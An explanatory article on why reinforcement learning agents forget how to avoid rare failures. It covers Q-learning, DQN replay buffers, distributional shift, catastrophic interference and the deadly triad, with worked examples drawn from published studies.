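# How Learning Agents Forget Rare Failures: Distributional Shift, Catastrophic Interference and the Limits of Replay Memory

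## What does a reinforcement learner know about failure, and where does it keep it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a board position, a video-game screen or the readings of a robot's sensors. It picks an action, then receives a number, called the reward, and the next state. It must learn from the rewards which actions work best in the long run, because nobody shows it the right ones. Some of the most informative rewards come from failures, such as a fall, a crash or a lost game.

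A reinforcement learner learns about failure by failing. Once it has learned to avoid a failure, it stops producing new examples of that failure. An agent that uses a neural network can then gradually forget what it learned, until it fails again. How this can happen depends on what the agent stores, which is less than one might think.

### Values and how they change

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, give the standard formalism in a few lines. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

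$$G(S_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} R(S_k)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 100 ten steps ahead counts for about 35 now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A value function estimates the expected return, either from a state or from taking a given action in a state. The second kind of estimate is called the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$. An agent that has Q-values can act by taking the action with the highest one, and this policy is called "greedy".

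Q-learning, the algorithm behind most of the work on forgotten failures, corrects these estimates after every step. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, gets reward $r$ and lands in $s'$. Then

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The part $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target, and the whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, or TD error: the gap between the target and the present estimate. The target itself contains a Q-value, so the agent is correcting one guess with the help of another. The name for this is bootstrapping. It stops only where an episode ends, because there the target is just the reward.

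A robot is in a corridor that ends at an open stairwell. Square B is next to the stairs, and square A is one step before it. Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and let all estimates start at zero. The robot steps forward from B, falls, and gets a reward of −100. The fall ends the episode, so the target is −100, the TD error is −100, and the new estimate for "forward at B" is $0 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -10$. After a second fall, the error is −90 and the estimate is −19. It takes 22 falls to bring the estimate below −90.

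Now suppose that, after those first two falls, other experience has taught the robot that turning back at B is worth 5. It steps from A to B for a reward of 1, and its old estimate for "forward at A" is 2. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, the TD error is 3.5, and the estimate rises to 2.35. The −19 doesn't affect this update, because the target uses only the value of the best action at B. This is correct, since B is harmless to a robot that turns back there. But it means that everything the robot has learned about the stairs is stored in that one number. If something pushed it above 5, the greedy policy would walk into the stairwell, even though the estimate had not been erased. The target for A would rise too, to 6.4 if the new estimate were 6.

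### A table and a network

Whether anything can change this value depends on how the agent stores its values. The simplest way is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Bagus and Gepperth (2022), in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*, point out that each Q-learning step then changes only the entry for the last state and action. The robot can spend a year at the other end of the building and its −19 will not change. For this reason, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, say that a tabular agent never forgets what it has learned about its environment's dynamics, no matter how its policy changes.

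A permanent estimate can still be wrong. The proof that tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If a robot falls twice and never falls again, its estimate stays at −19, though the true value is −100. That is enough to keep it off the stairs as long as its estimate for turning back is higher.

The trouble with tables is size. An Atari 2600 screen has 210 by 160 pixels and 128 possible colours, which allows $128^{33600}$ different images. Almost none of them ever occur, but an agent also hardly ever sees the same one twice, and a table has nothing to offer about a screen it has no entry for. A neural network has no separate entries. It computes $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for every state from one common set of weights $\theta$, and the update adjusts those weights:

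$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

Here $y$ is the target, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ gives the direction in which each weight must move to raise the estimate. Bagus and Gepperth note that such an update modifies all the trainable parameters. A robot with a network may therefore treat an unfamiliar stairwell with caution after falling down a similar one, which a robot with a table could not do. An update made in the cafeteria can also change the value of "forward at B" while the robot is nowhere near B. The size and direction of that change depend on how the gradients of the two states line up.

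In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, Robert French (1997) put lookup tables and standard neural networks at opposite ends of a spectrum. Adding new information to a table leaves its existing entries intact, but the table cannot generalise. A standard network generalises because its internal representations overlap, and it loses old information for the same reason. Other designs fall in between, but a learner facing a large state space can hardly give up generalisation altogether.

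### The deep Q-network

Researchers have mostly studied forgotten failures in the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network takes the last four screens as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each available action. With the same architecture and settings for every game, it outperformed all earlier approaches on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

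When Q-learning uses a neural network, bootstrapping means that the network being trained also produces its own targets, whereas in supervised learning the correct answers exist before training starts. Each change to the weights therefore moves the targets too, including those for states unrelated to the change. Mnih and colleagues wrote their loss function with the target's weights frozen at the previous iteration. Implementations usually do this with a target network, a second copy of the Q-network that supplies the targets and copies the current weights only periodically. The targets stay fixed between these updates, but each update also copies any errors the main network has picked up, so the target network slows the feedback of errors into the targets without stopping it.

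DQN's other device is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent learns from random batches of these transitions (32 per batch in the Atari experiments) rather than only from the step it has just taken. This breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive screens. It also averages the training data over many past versions of the policy, which Mnih and colleagues argued protects against oscillation and divergence.

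A DQN agent keeps what it has learned about failure in two places: in its weights, as a value mixed up with everything else the network has learned, and in its replay buffer, as a record of what happened. Later learning cannot alter that record, though the buffer can discard it. In the 2013 experiments the buffer held the latest million frames of a ten-million-frame run, so a failure from early on was gone well before the end. Mnih and colleagues noted that their buffer did not single out important transitions and always overwrote the oldest. If the agent stores one transition and draws one batch of 32 at each step, a stored transition will be drawn 32 times on average before it is overwritten, whatever the buffer's size. A bigger buffer only spreads those draws over a longer time.

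The record may also leave out how serious a failure was. To use one learning rate for all games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Under that rule, the buffer stores the same reward, −1, for a fall down the stairs and a scratch on the paintwork.

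### Which states the agent learns from

With a shared set of weights, it matters a great deal how often each state turns up in training. The state distribution is the share of the data that each state makes up, either in what the agent gathers or in what it trains on. A policy has a state distribution of its own: follow the policy for a long time and count. DQN minimises the squared TD error averaged over the data,

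$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \rho}\left[\left(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\rho$ gives the frequency of each state and action. Rare states count for little in this average, however much depends on them. Suppose that "forward at B" makes up one part in a million of the data and that its estimate is wrong by 50. It then adds $50^2 / 10^6 = 0.0025$ to the loss. An error of 0.05 in every other state adds the same amount, and a network that trades the one for the other looks no worse by its own measure.

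A distributional shift is any change in the state distribution. It can come from the agent's own learning. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a player whose best action is to move left, so that samples from the left-hand side dominate its training data. If the best action switches to the right, the data switch too, even though the game has not changed. Bagus and Gepperth describe this as a form of concept drift, which continues as the agent explores less. A shift can also come from a change in the world, which they call environment shift. They produced this with a simulated line-following robot that drove 50,000 steps on a straight track, then 50,000 on a track that also had left-hand curves, then 50,000 on one that curved both ways. Both causes operated together in their experiment.

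A change in the world and a change in the robot's behavior require different things of its memory. If someone bricks up the stairwell, the −100 is out of date and the robot should forget it. If the robot has only stopped going there, the −100 is still accurate and forgetting it is a mistake. Methods that help an agent adapt quickly to a changed world may therefore be wrong for an agent whose world hasn't changed.

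Random exploration slows the shift that the agent itself causes, but it helps little when failure takes several wrong moves in a row. DQN normally takes the greedy action and, with a small probability $\epsilon$, a random one instead. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there. With two actions available, such an agent makes the wrong move by accident on 5% of its steps. If a single wrong move leads to failure, the agent will keep failing and learning from it. If failure takes five wrong moves in a row, the chance of making them by accident is about one in 3.2 million per attempt.

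### Failures that skill removes, and failures that it does not

A failure state is a catastrophic state that a good policy would rarely or never enter. Lipton and colleagues speak of "avoidable catastrophes" and assume that someone can recognise them, at least after the fact. Danger states are those from which the agent can reach a failure state within a small, fixed number of steps. If that number is two, both A and B are danger states in the corridor. The idea makes sense only where the world limits how much can change in one step. Lipton and colleagues observe that every state would be a danger state if each led directly to every other, but that a parked car is not underwater a second later.

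Their formal definition also requires that the best policy seldom visits the danger states. This assumption is stronger than it may appear, since a robot that delivers post to the office beside the stairs has to go to B every day. A state's nearness to failure is separate from its value, as the update at A showed, and Q-learning records only the value.

Other failures happen whatever the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, by Frank, Mannor and Precup, studies rare and significant events that occur "independently of the actions selected by the controlling agent". If the agent meets such events only at their natural frequency, learning tends to be slow and its estimates vary widely from run to run. If a ceiling tile drops on the robot once in every 100,000 steps, the robot has about ten examples after a million steps and about a hundred after ten million. New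 examples keep arriving at that rate however much its policy improves. Falls on the stairs, by contrast, are common while the robot is clumsy and become rare as it improves. Many real accidents are somewhere in between, with a rate that skill lowers but cannot bring to zero. The more an agent can reduce a failure through skill, the more it depends on old examples to keep avoiding it.

### Where the idea of catastrophic interference comes from

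Long before DQN, psychologists who used neural networks to model human memory had found that new learning could destroy old learning. In a review of the early work, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) credits the discovery to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 ("connectionist" is an older word for neural-network models). McCloskey and Cohen trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9) until it got all of them right, then on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%, and after five more rounds it was 1%. By the fifteenth round, the network got none of them right.

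Researchers had expected some interference, which people also show. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and gradually forgot the first pairs. The network's loss was surprisingly fast and complete, which gave the effect its name. Catastrophic interference is the damage that training on some inputs does to what a network has learned about others, and forgetting is the resulting loss. Ratcliff found it in networks of several types and sizes. Researchers suspected that it was caused by the single set of shared weights, which also lets networks generalise.

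In the arithmetic experiment, McCloskey and Cohen removed the ones facts from the training data all at once and could retest them whenever they liked. A reinforcement learner such as the robot gradually removes failures from its own data as it gets better at avoiding them. Unless someone sets up a separate test, the first sign that it has forgotten them may be another failure.

Forgetting also varies in depth. McCloskey and Cohen used a strict measure, counting an answer as lost if any output unit was more than 0.5 away from its correct value. Hetherington and Seidenberg later measured how long a network took to relearn the old material instead, and they often found that a network that seemed to have lost everything recovered it very quickly. Not all forgetting was this shallow, according to French's 1999 review. Quick relearning helps with addition facts, but it helps less when a robot can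 relearn about the stairs only by falling down them.

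## Why do agents return to failures they had learned to avoid?

Once the robot at the stairwell has learned to turn back at B, nearly all its new transitions come from parts of the building with no stairs. These transitions don't correct its estimate of the value of "forward at B", so over many updates the estimate can drift upward until the robot steps forward and falls. The fall adds a new stair transition to the data, the estimate drops, and the robot turns back at B again for a while.

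Lipton and colleagues call this loop the Sisyphean curse, after the man in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever. They set it out in three steps:

- Training on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ gives a safe policy $\pi_s$.
- Acting with $\pi_s$ gives a new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, in which failures are very rare.
- Training on $\mathcal{D}'$ gives a policy $\pi_d$ that fails again.

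An agent that avoids a failure stops recording new examples of it, but training on the remaining data doesn't necessarily bring the failure back. The value the agent learned for the dangerous action might stay the same or drift lower, which would be harmless. Lipton and colleagues claim only that nothing prevents a relapse. Experiments are needed to show whether relapses happen and whether missing data cause them.

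### A hill with a cliff at the top

Lipton and colleagues built a very small game, Adventure Seeker, to produce the loop. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is one number $s$ between 0 and 1, the player's position, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. There are two actions, left ($a=-1$) and right ($a=+1$), and each turn moves the player by

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01\,a_t + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.01^2)$$

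where $\eta$ is random noise about as large as the step itself. The reward on each turn is $s_t$, so height pays. A player who goes past either end of the hill falls off, and the episode ends with no further reward.

The solution is to move right when the player is below a threshold and left when the player is above it. A DQN quickly finds such a policy, but with further training it collapses to one that moves right from every position, and the player walks off the top. In the first version of their paper, from 2016, Lipton and colleagues reported that the agent oscillated between the two policies and, in every run, settled into a constant rate of falls per turn that more training did not lower. The agent failed both when it learned online and when it used experience replay.

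Lipton and colleagues attribute the agent's habit of always moving right to the shape of the reward function, which some arithmetic helps illustrate. Starting from the middle of the hill, a player who always moves right falls after about 50 turns, with about 37 points. A player who climbs to 0.9 and hovers there also has about 37 points after 50 turns. The totals diverge only after that, when the second player keeps collecting 0.9 points per turn and the first collects nothing. Moving right is the better action over most of the hill, and the evidence against it comes from the last few hundredths before the edge.

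A good policy rarely takes the player near the edge. A player hovering at 0.9 drifts back by 0.01 per turn whenever it strays higher, so the chance of finding it another 0.1 up is roughly $e^{-20}$, on the order of one turn in a billion. If the agent also makes a random wrong move on 5% of turns, the chance is closer to one in a million. The training data then consist almost entirely of turns on which a higher position was better. A network that fits a smooth curve to those data and extends it to the edge will overvalue moving right at 0.99, where the true value drops sharply. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but Lipton and colleagues did not test it by tracking the network's values near the edge.

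Their other example was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, yet DQN again settled at a constant rate of failures per turn. This is weaker evidence for the loop than Adventure Seeker, where the agent had a near-optimal policy and lost it. In Cart-Pole, the constant failure rate could also have arisen because the agent never learned to balance well enough, or because its random exploration sometimes knocked the pole over.

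### Freezing a Pong player

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this more directly in *Trial without Error*, where they aimed to train agents on Atari games without a single catastrophe. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. This is harmless in the ordinary game, but it is easy to recognise, and the agent can avoid it by moving up at the last moment.

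In one experiment, a human blocked an agent's bad actions for an initial period, after which the agent received a penalty for each catastrophe. The penalty exceeded the best possible score for a whole game by 46 points, so no score could offset a catastrophe. The agent learned to avoid the zone where catastrophes occurred most of the time, but its catastrophe rate seemed to level off above zero.

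To find out why, Saunders and colleagues studied a second agent. A classifier trained on human decisions blocked its catastrophic actions, but the agent was still penalized for each attempt, so they could count attempts after it had mastered the game. The agent used A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy network on recent experience and keeps no replay buffer. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent normally draws its action at random from those probabilities. Saunders and colleagues tested two changes. One made the agent always take its most probable action, which removes accidents due to the random draw. The other set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the weights.

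| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes while it was learning. With its weights frozen, it attempted one about once in 330 episodes, and when it also stopped sampling its actions at random, it never did. Saunders and colleagues concluded that this "strongly suggests that catastrophic forgetting is the problem". They also tracked the probability the agent assigned to a catastrophic action after it had mastered the game. This probability kept varying between $10^{-9}$, which is appropriate, and 0.3, which is high enough for the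 agent to try the action again soon.

In the second row, removing the random draw made the agent more than six times worse while it was still learning, when it should have made the agent safer. One possible reason is that the agent now always takes its most probable action. If a bad action becomes the most probable one in some state, the agent takes it every time it reaches that state, until an update makes another action more probable. The comparison without the random draw is also the more statistically convincing of the two. The rate of 0.079 is more than four standard errors from zero, whereas the drop from 0.012 to 0.003 is only about two standard errors.

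### Forgetting or jitter?

The Pong test shows that continued learning causes most of the failures, but it doesn't show that forgetting is the reason. Setting the learning rate to zero stops forgetting along with every other effect of updates on the policy. For example, this agent's training objective included a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which could have raised the probability of a bad action without any loss of memory. Freezing the weights also preserves whatever policy the agent has at that moment, so the zero in the last row means that the agent had reached a safe policy, but doesn't explain why the agent kept leaving that policy.

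The main rival explanation is that each update changes the policy slightly in many states, whether or not the agent has visited them lately. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the greedy action before and after single updates on 15 Atari games. In a typical DQN run, it changed in about 10% of states per update. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the policy was arguably optimal and its score had stopped changing, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update.

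Schaul and colleagues then ruled out several causes. In one test, they kept training a well-trained agent on data from a fixed policy, so the state distribution no longer shifted, and the churn stayed high. It also stayed high when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the observed returns. It fell dramatically only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. A policy can therefore change constantly without any distributional shift.

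Agents that learn a policy directly, as the Pong agent did, can be just as unsteady. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that a single update can lead to a wide range of returns in continuous control tasks. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured this spread for PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, on four simulated walking and running tasks. They made a single update from the same starting weights with each of many different batches, then scored every resulting policy. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 106 on one task to 799 on another. With only one update, none of these policies had time to forget anything gradually.

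Jitter alone doesn't easily explain why an agent returns to a severe failure, however. Schaul and colleagues found less churn where the gap in value between the best action and the runner-up was larger, and an algorithm that widens those gaps reduced churn substantially. At the stairwell, the robot values turning back at 5 and going forward at −19, so a small disturbance won't reverse their order. Something has to narrow the gap before one update can do so.

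The two explanations are also related, since jitter could disturb what the agent has learned and missing data could prevent the damage from being repaired. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as unexpected change in a network's outputs for states outside the batch it has just trained on. Churn is therefore interference from a single update. Later batches repair the damage in states that the agent keeps visiting, but in a state that it avoids, the damage can accumulate until the agent returns and fails.

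The explanations make different predictions. If values fade because the agent lacks data on failures, the risk of a relapse should grow with the time since the last failure, and putting old failures back into training should lower it. If jitter alone causes relapses, the risk should be about the same regardless of the time since the last failure, and old failures shouldn't help much. A swing between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3 fits either explanation, so telling them apart requires knowing when the high values occur. Lipton and colleagues found that sampling catastrophic states more often did no better than plain DQN, which counts somewhat against the simplest missing-data explanation.

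### Training on a good player's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of the missing data. They trained a DQN agent on Atari games for part of its training budget and then split it into two identical copies. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the other kept learning from the first one's games. Both copies started as good players, so the second copy's new training data contained very few examples of the actions that a good player avoids. The second copy also could not act on its own errors and see what followed.

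With the player frozen, the learning copy's play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. Freezing the replay buffer instead led to a similar but slower collapse. The copy still estimated values accurately for the actions in its data, but it misjudged actions that the data rarely contained and overestimated some of them. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to choose these overestimated actions. The collapse also occurred when the copy learned from actual returns, without bootstrapping.

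An agent that collects its own data can correct an overvalued action by taking it and getting less reward than it predicted. Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much of its own data an agent needs by letting a second learner, trained on an active agent's games, add some games of its own. The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the second learner's data was its own, and disappeared when half was. Two studies of language models, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (2025), also found less forgetting when a model trained on its own current output, so an agent's own data can help as well as cause problems.

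The robot's value estimates stay accurate partly because it learns from its mistakes, but at the stairwell a mistake is a fall. A deep Q-learner may normally maintain its values through this loop of forgetting a failure, repeating it and learning to avoid it again. The loop becomes unacceptable only where repeating the failure does serious harm.

The experiment doesn't settle the Pong case. A learner's own games contain many kinds of deviation, most of them harmless, so we can't conclude that failures in particular fixed the problem. Pong was also the exception among the games tested. Ostrovski and colleagues explain that it has only three actions and that in many states no choice has irreversible consequences, so its greedy policies are fairly robust to errors in the value estimates. The evidence that data with few mistakes can ruin a good policy is therefore weakest in Pong, the game that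 Saunders and colleagues used.

### Skills fade in the same way

If missing data cause agents to forget how to avoid failures, agents should also lose useful skills in any part of their world that they stop visiting or can't yet reach. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested this with agents that had already learned part of a task before training on the whole of it (fine-tuning). They divided the states of a task into Close, which the agent meets from the start, and Far, which it can reach only through Close. The rules of the task stay the same throughout, and only the agent's position in it changes.

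Researchers first trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, then trained it on the whole game from the first room. The agent took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7 again. The researchers tested it in that room throughout, and its success rate there fell considerably in the meantime. The rate began to recover once the agent reached the room again, but it never returned to its original level.

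Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a simulated robot arm to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The arm had already mastered the last two stages, but after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate at the final stage had fallen to zero. It still gave high probability to some of the correct actions, but one wrong action can make a long sequence fail, so a partial loss was enough to make the arm fail the stage. By 500,000 steps, the correct actions had become improbable everywhere along the expert's path. The arm later relearned the stage with a different policy, and on the whole task it did hardly better than one trained from scratch.

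The third environment was NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels change with every run. The agent had learned to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded transitions, and it scored over 5,000 points before fine-tuning. It rarely got beyond the first level, so the deeper levels were Far even though it had some skill there. Plain fine-tuning made the agent worse, and it did not recover. Adding a penalty for departing from the original policy raised the score to over 10,000.

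These results are evidence against pure jitter, which should damage skill on Close and Far states alike because the same updates act on both. Instead, the agents improved on Close states while their skill on Far states collapsed. Two remedies provide further evidence. Kickstarting holds the agent to its original policy only in the states it currently visits, while behavioural cloning does so in stored states from the earlier training. In NetHack, the puzzle level Sokoban is too deep in the dungeon for the agent to reach early in fine-tuning. Kickstarting did poorly at preserving the agent's skill there, while cloning kept training the agent on the solution. On the robot task, cloning brought success on all four stages to 80%.

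Some of the loss at Sokoban may instead have occurred because solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward. Wołczyk and colleagues note that the plain agent pursued strategies that brought rewards sooner. They also note that preserving an old policy can do harm if that policy was poor. The forgetting persisted in networks of different sizes, but they tested none with more than a billion parameters.

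*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides newer evidence on timing from agents that learned four simulated parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps on each. The experimenters changed the task, so the shift did not come from the agents' own caution. Agents trained with PPO or Drama showed signs of forgetting after the task switches. Agents trained with SAC, which uses a replay buffer, kept their skill at perpendicular parking during the next task, while the buffer still held plenty of examples of it. They lost the skill as those examples became a smaller share of the training data.

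## How does learning in one state corrupt the value of another?

Missing data cannot change a network's weights, so if the estimated value of a state the agent avoids drifts, updates made in other states must have changed it. Calculus gives the size and direction of that change.

### One update, two states

Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ estimates the value $V(s;\theta)$ of each state, and the agent makes an update at state $u$, where the TD error is $\delta_u$. The weights change by $\alpha\,\delta_u\nabla_\theta V(u)$. The value of any other state $v$ then changes, to a first approximation, by

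$$\Delta V(v) \approx \alpha\,\delta_u\,k(u,v), \qquad k(u,v) = \nabla_\theta V(u)\cdot\nabla_\theta V(v)$$

This is the step size times the TD error at $u$ times the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product is large when the weights that matter for $u$ also matter for $v$, and in the same direction. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the same expression for Q-values, with state-action pairs in place of states. The function $k$ is called the neural tangent kernel. In a table, $k(u,v)$ is zero for different entries. The approximation omits terms that grow with the square of the weight change, so it fails if the steps are too big.

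Whether the change helps or harms depends on the existing error at $v$. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the sign of $\delta_u\delta_v k(u,v)$. If it is positive, the update at $u$ also reduces the error at $v$, which is generalisation. For example, a robot that overvalues stepping forward at two similar stairwells can learn about both from one fall. If the sign is negative, the update increases the error at $v$, which is interference.

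If a danger state's value is already correct, $\delta_v = 0$ and this product is also zero. The change in its squared error is then the next term, $\alpha^2\delta_u^2k(u,v)^2$, which is never negative, so any update elsewhere that moves the value makes it less accurate.

### A danger state that drifts to zero

With a linear value function, we can calculate the interference exactly. Suppose each state has two features and its value is $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2$, so that the gradient is the feature vector. A common state, such as a stretch of corridor, has features (1, 0), and a similar-looking danger state has features (0.8, 0.6). Their inner product is 0.8, so an update made in the corridor adds 80% as much to the danger state's value as it adds to the corridor's.

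The robot starts with weights of 0 and −16.7, which give the corridor a value of 0 and the danger state a value of −10. Both are correct. Then the robot gets better at its rounds, and the corridor's true value rises to 12.5. With a step size of 0.1, the values change as follows if the robot trains only on the corridor:

| Updates in the corridor | Value of the corridor | Value of the danger state |
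|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −9 |
| 7 | 6.5 | −4.8 |
| 22 | 11.3 | −1.0 |
| Many | 12.5 | 0 |

Each of these updates was correct for the corridor, and the error on the training data fell to zero. But the robot now rates the danger state as harmless, even though it never sampled that state. If the corridor's value rose further, to 15, the danger state's estimated value would rise to +2, making it look attractive.

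The model can represent both values correctly, since weights of 12.5 and −33.3 give the corridor 12.5 and the danger state −10. But the second weight has no effect on the corridor's value, so training in the corridor cannot change that weight. Only samples of the danger state can, and they correct the error slowly. Each sample closes 10% of the gap between the danger state's estimated and correct values, but also lowers the corridor's value. Later updates in the corridor push the first weight back up, which leaves a net repair of 3.6%. Closing half the gap therefore takes 19 samples, compared with seven for a table.

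In a real network, the gradients change during learning and some of their inner products are negative, so a danger state's value can also drift downward, which is harmless. But an improving agent mostly revises its estimates upward, and the gradients of similar states tend to have positive inner products. The value of a danger state that resembles safe ones is therefore more likely to drift upward. This would also fit the collapse in Adventure Seeker, where the cliff edge is next to the area with the highest reward.

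### What bootstrapping adds

In Q-learning, a wrong value at $v$ can also enter the target for every state that leads to $v$, whereas in supervised learning the damage would end at $v$. At the stairwell, a drifting estimate for "forward at B" starts to inflate A's value once it exceeds the estimate for turning back.

Taking the maximum over actions tends to keep overestimates and discard underestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is +0.5 on average. With ten actions, the largest is almost +1 on average. A common remedy, double Q-learning, uses one network to choose the action and another to value it, so an overestimate in the first is less likely to recur in the second.

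Achiam and colleagues describe how the two effects can reinforce each other. A network generalises a little too optimistically to actions missing from the data. Bootstrapping carries this overestimate into the values of states in the data. The network then generalises from these inflated values back to the missing actions, whose values rise again. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) cites cases in which even a frequently visited state keeps a wrong Q-value because its target depends on one the agent doesn't visit.

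When failure ends the episode, the learning target for the last step is just the reward received. Recorded failures are therefore among the few training examples whose targets don't change as the agent's value estimates change, and a skilled agent produces hardly any of them.

### When values run away

Under some conditions, the loop makes the estimates grow without limit. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, named these conditions the "deadly triad": function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Learning is off-policy when the data come from a different policy than the one whose values the agent is estimating. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DQN does all three. Its learning is off-policy because it replays transitions from its own earlier policies.

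van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the problem with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that has two states and a single weight $w$. The first state has the value $w$ and leads to the second, which has the value $2w$ and mostly leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. An update at the first state changes the weight by

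$$\Delta w = \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \alpha(2\gamma - 1)w$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update at the first state increases $w$ by 8%, so $w$ is ten times its original size after 30 updates. It keeps growing because each increase in $w$ raises the target by almost twice as much as it raises the estimate. Each update at the second state shrinks $w$ by about 4%, so two of them cancel one update at the first. An agent that trains on states as often as it meets them makes many more than two updates at the second state for each one at the first, and $w$ goes to zero. If the agent trains on both states equally often, or only on the first, $w$ diverges.

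The second state here represents a state the agent has stopped sampling. The agent still uses its value to compute targets, but no update corrects that value. A target network only slows the divergence.

For Q-values in general, Achiam and colleagues write the expected effect of an update as

$$Q' \approx Q + \alpha K D\left(\mathcal{T}Q - Q\right)$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of all the inner products, $D$ holds the frequency of each state and action in the data, and $\mathcal{T}Q$ is the vector of bootstrapped targets. The three parts of the triad each have a term, and the terms multiply. For a fixed $K$, Achiam and colleagues proved that updates shrink the overall error if two conditions hold. One is that the steps are not too large. The other requires, for every entry $i$,

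$$\frac{\sum_{j \neq i}\rho_j\,|K_{ij}|}{\rho_i\,K_{ii}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the entry's share of the data. In words, everything the other entries do to $i$ must be small beside what its own samples do. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the outside influence may be at most 1/199 of its own. Take the corridor and the danger state again, and let the danger state make up 0.1% of the data. The corridor's influence on it exceeds the limit about 160,000 times over. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and learning often works where it fails, so this doesn't prove that the values will diverge. It does show that rare states have the weakest guarantee.

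Textbooks differ slightly on what causes divergence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes it to bootstrapping methods generally not minimising any fixed objective, and notes that linear TD learning is guaranteed to converge when trained on data from the current policy. *Learning to Play* (2026) also recommends such data but mentions a case in which training diverged despite its use.

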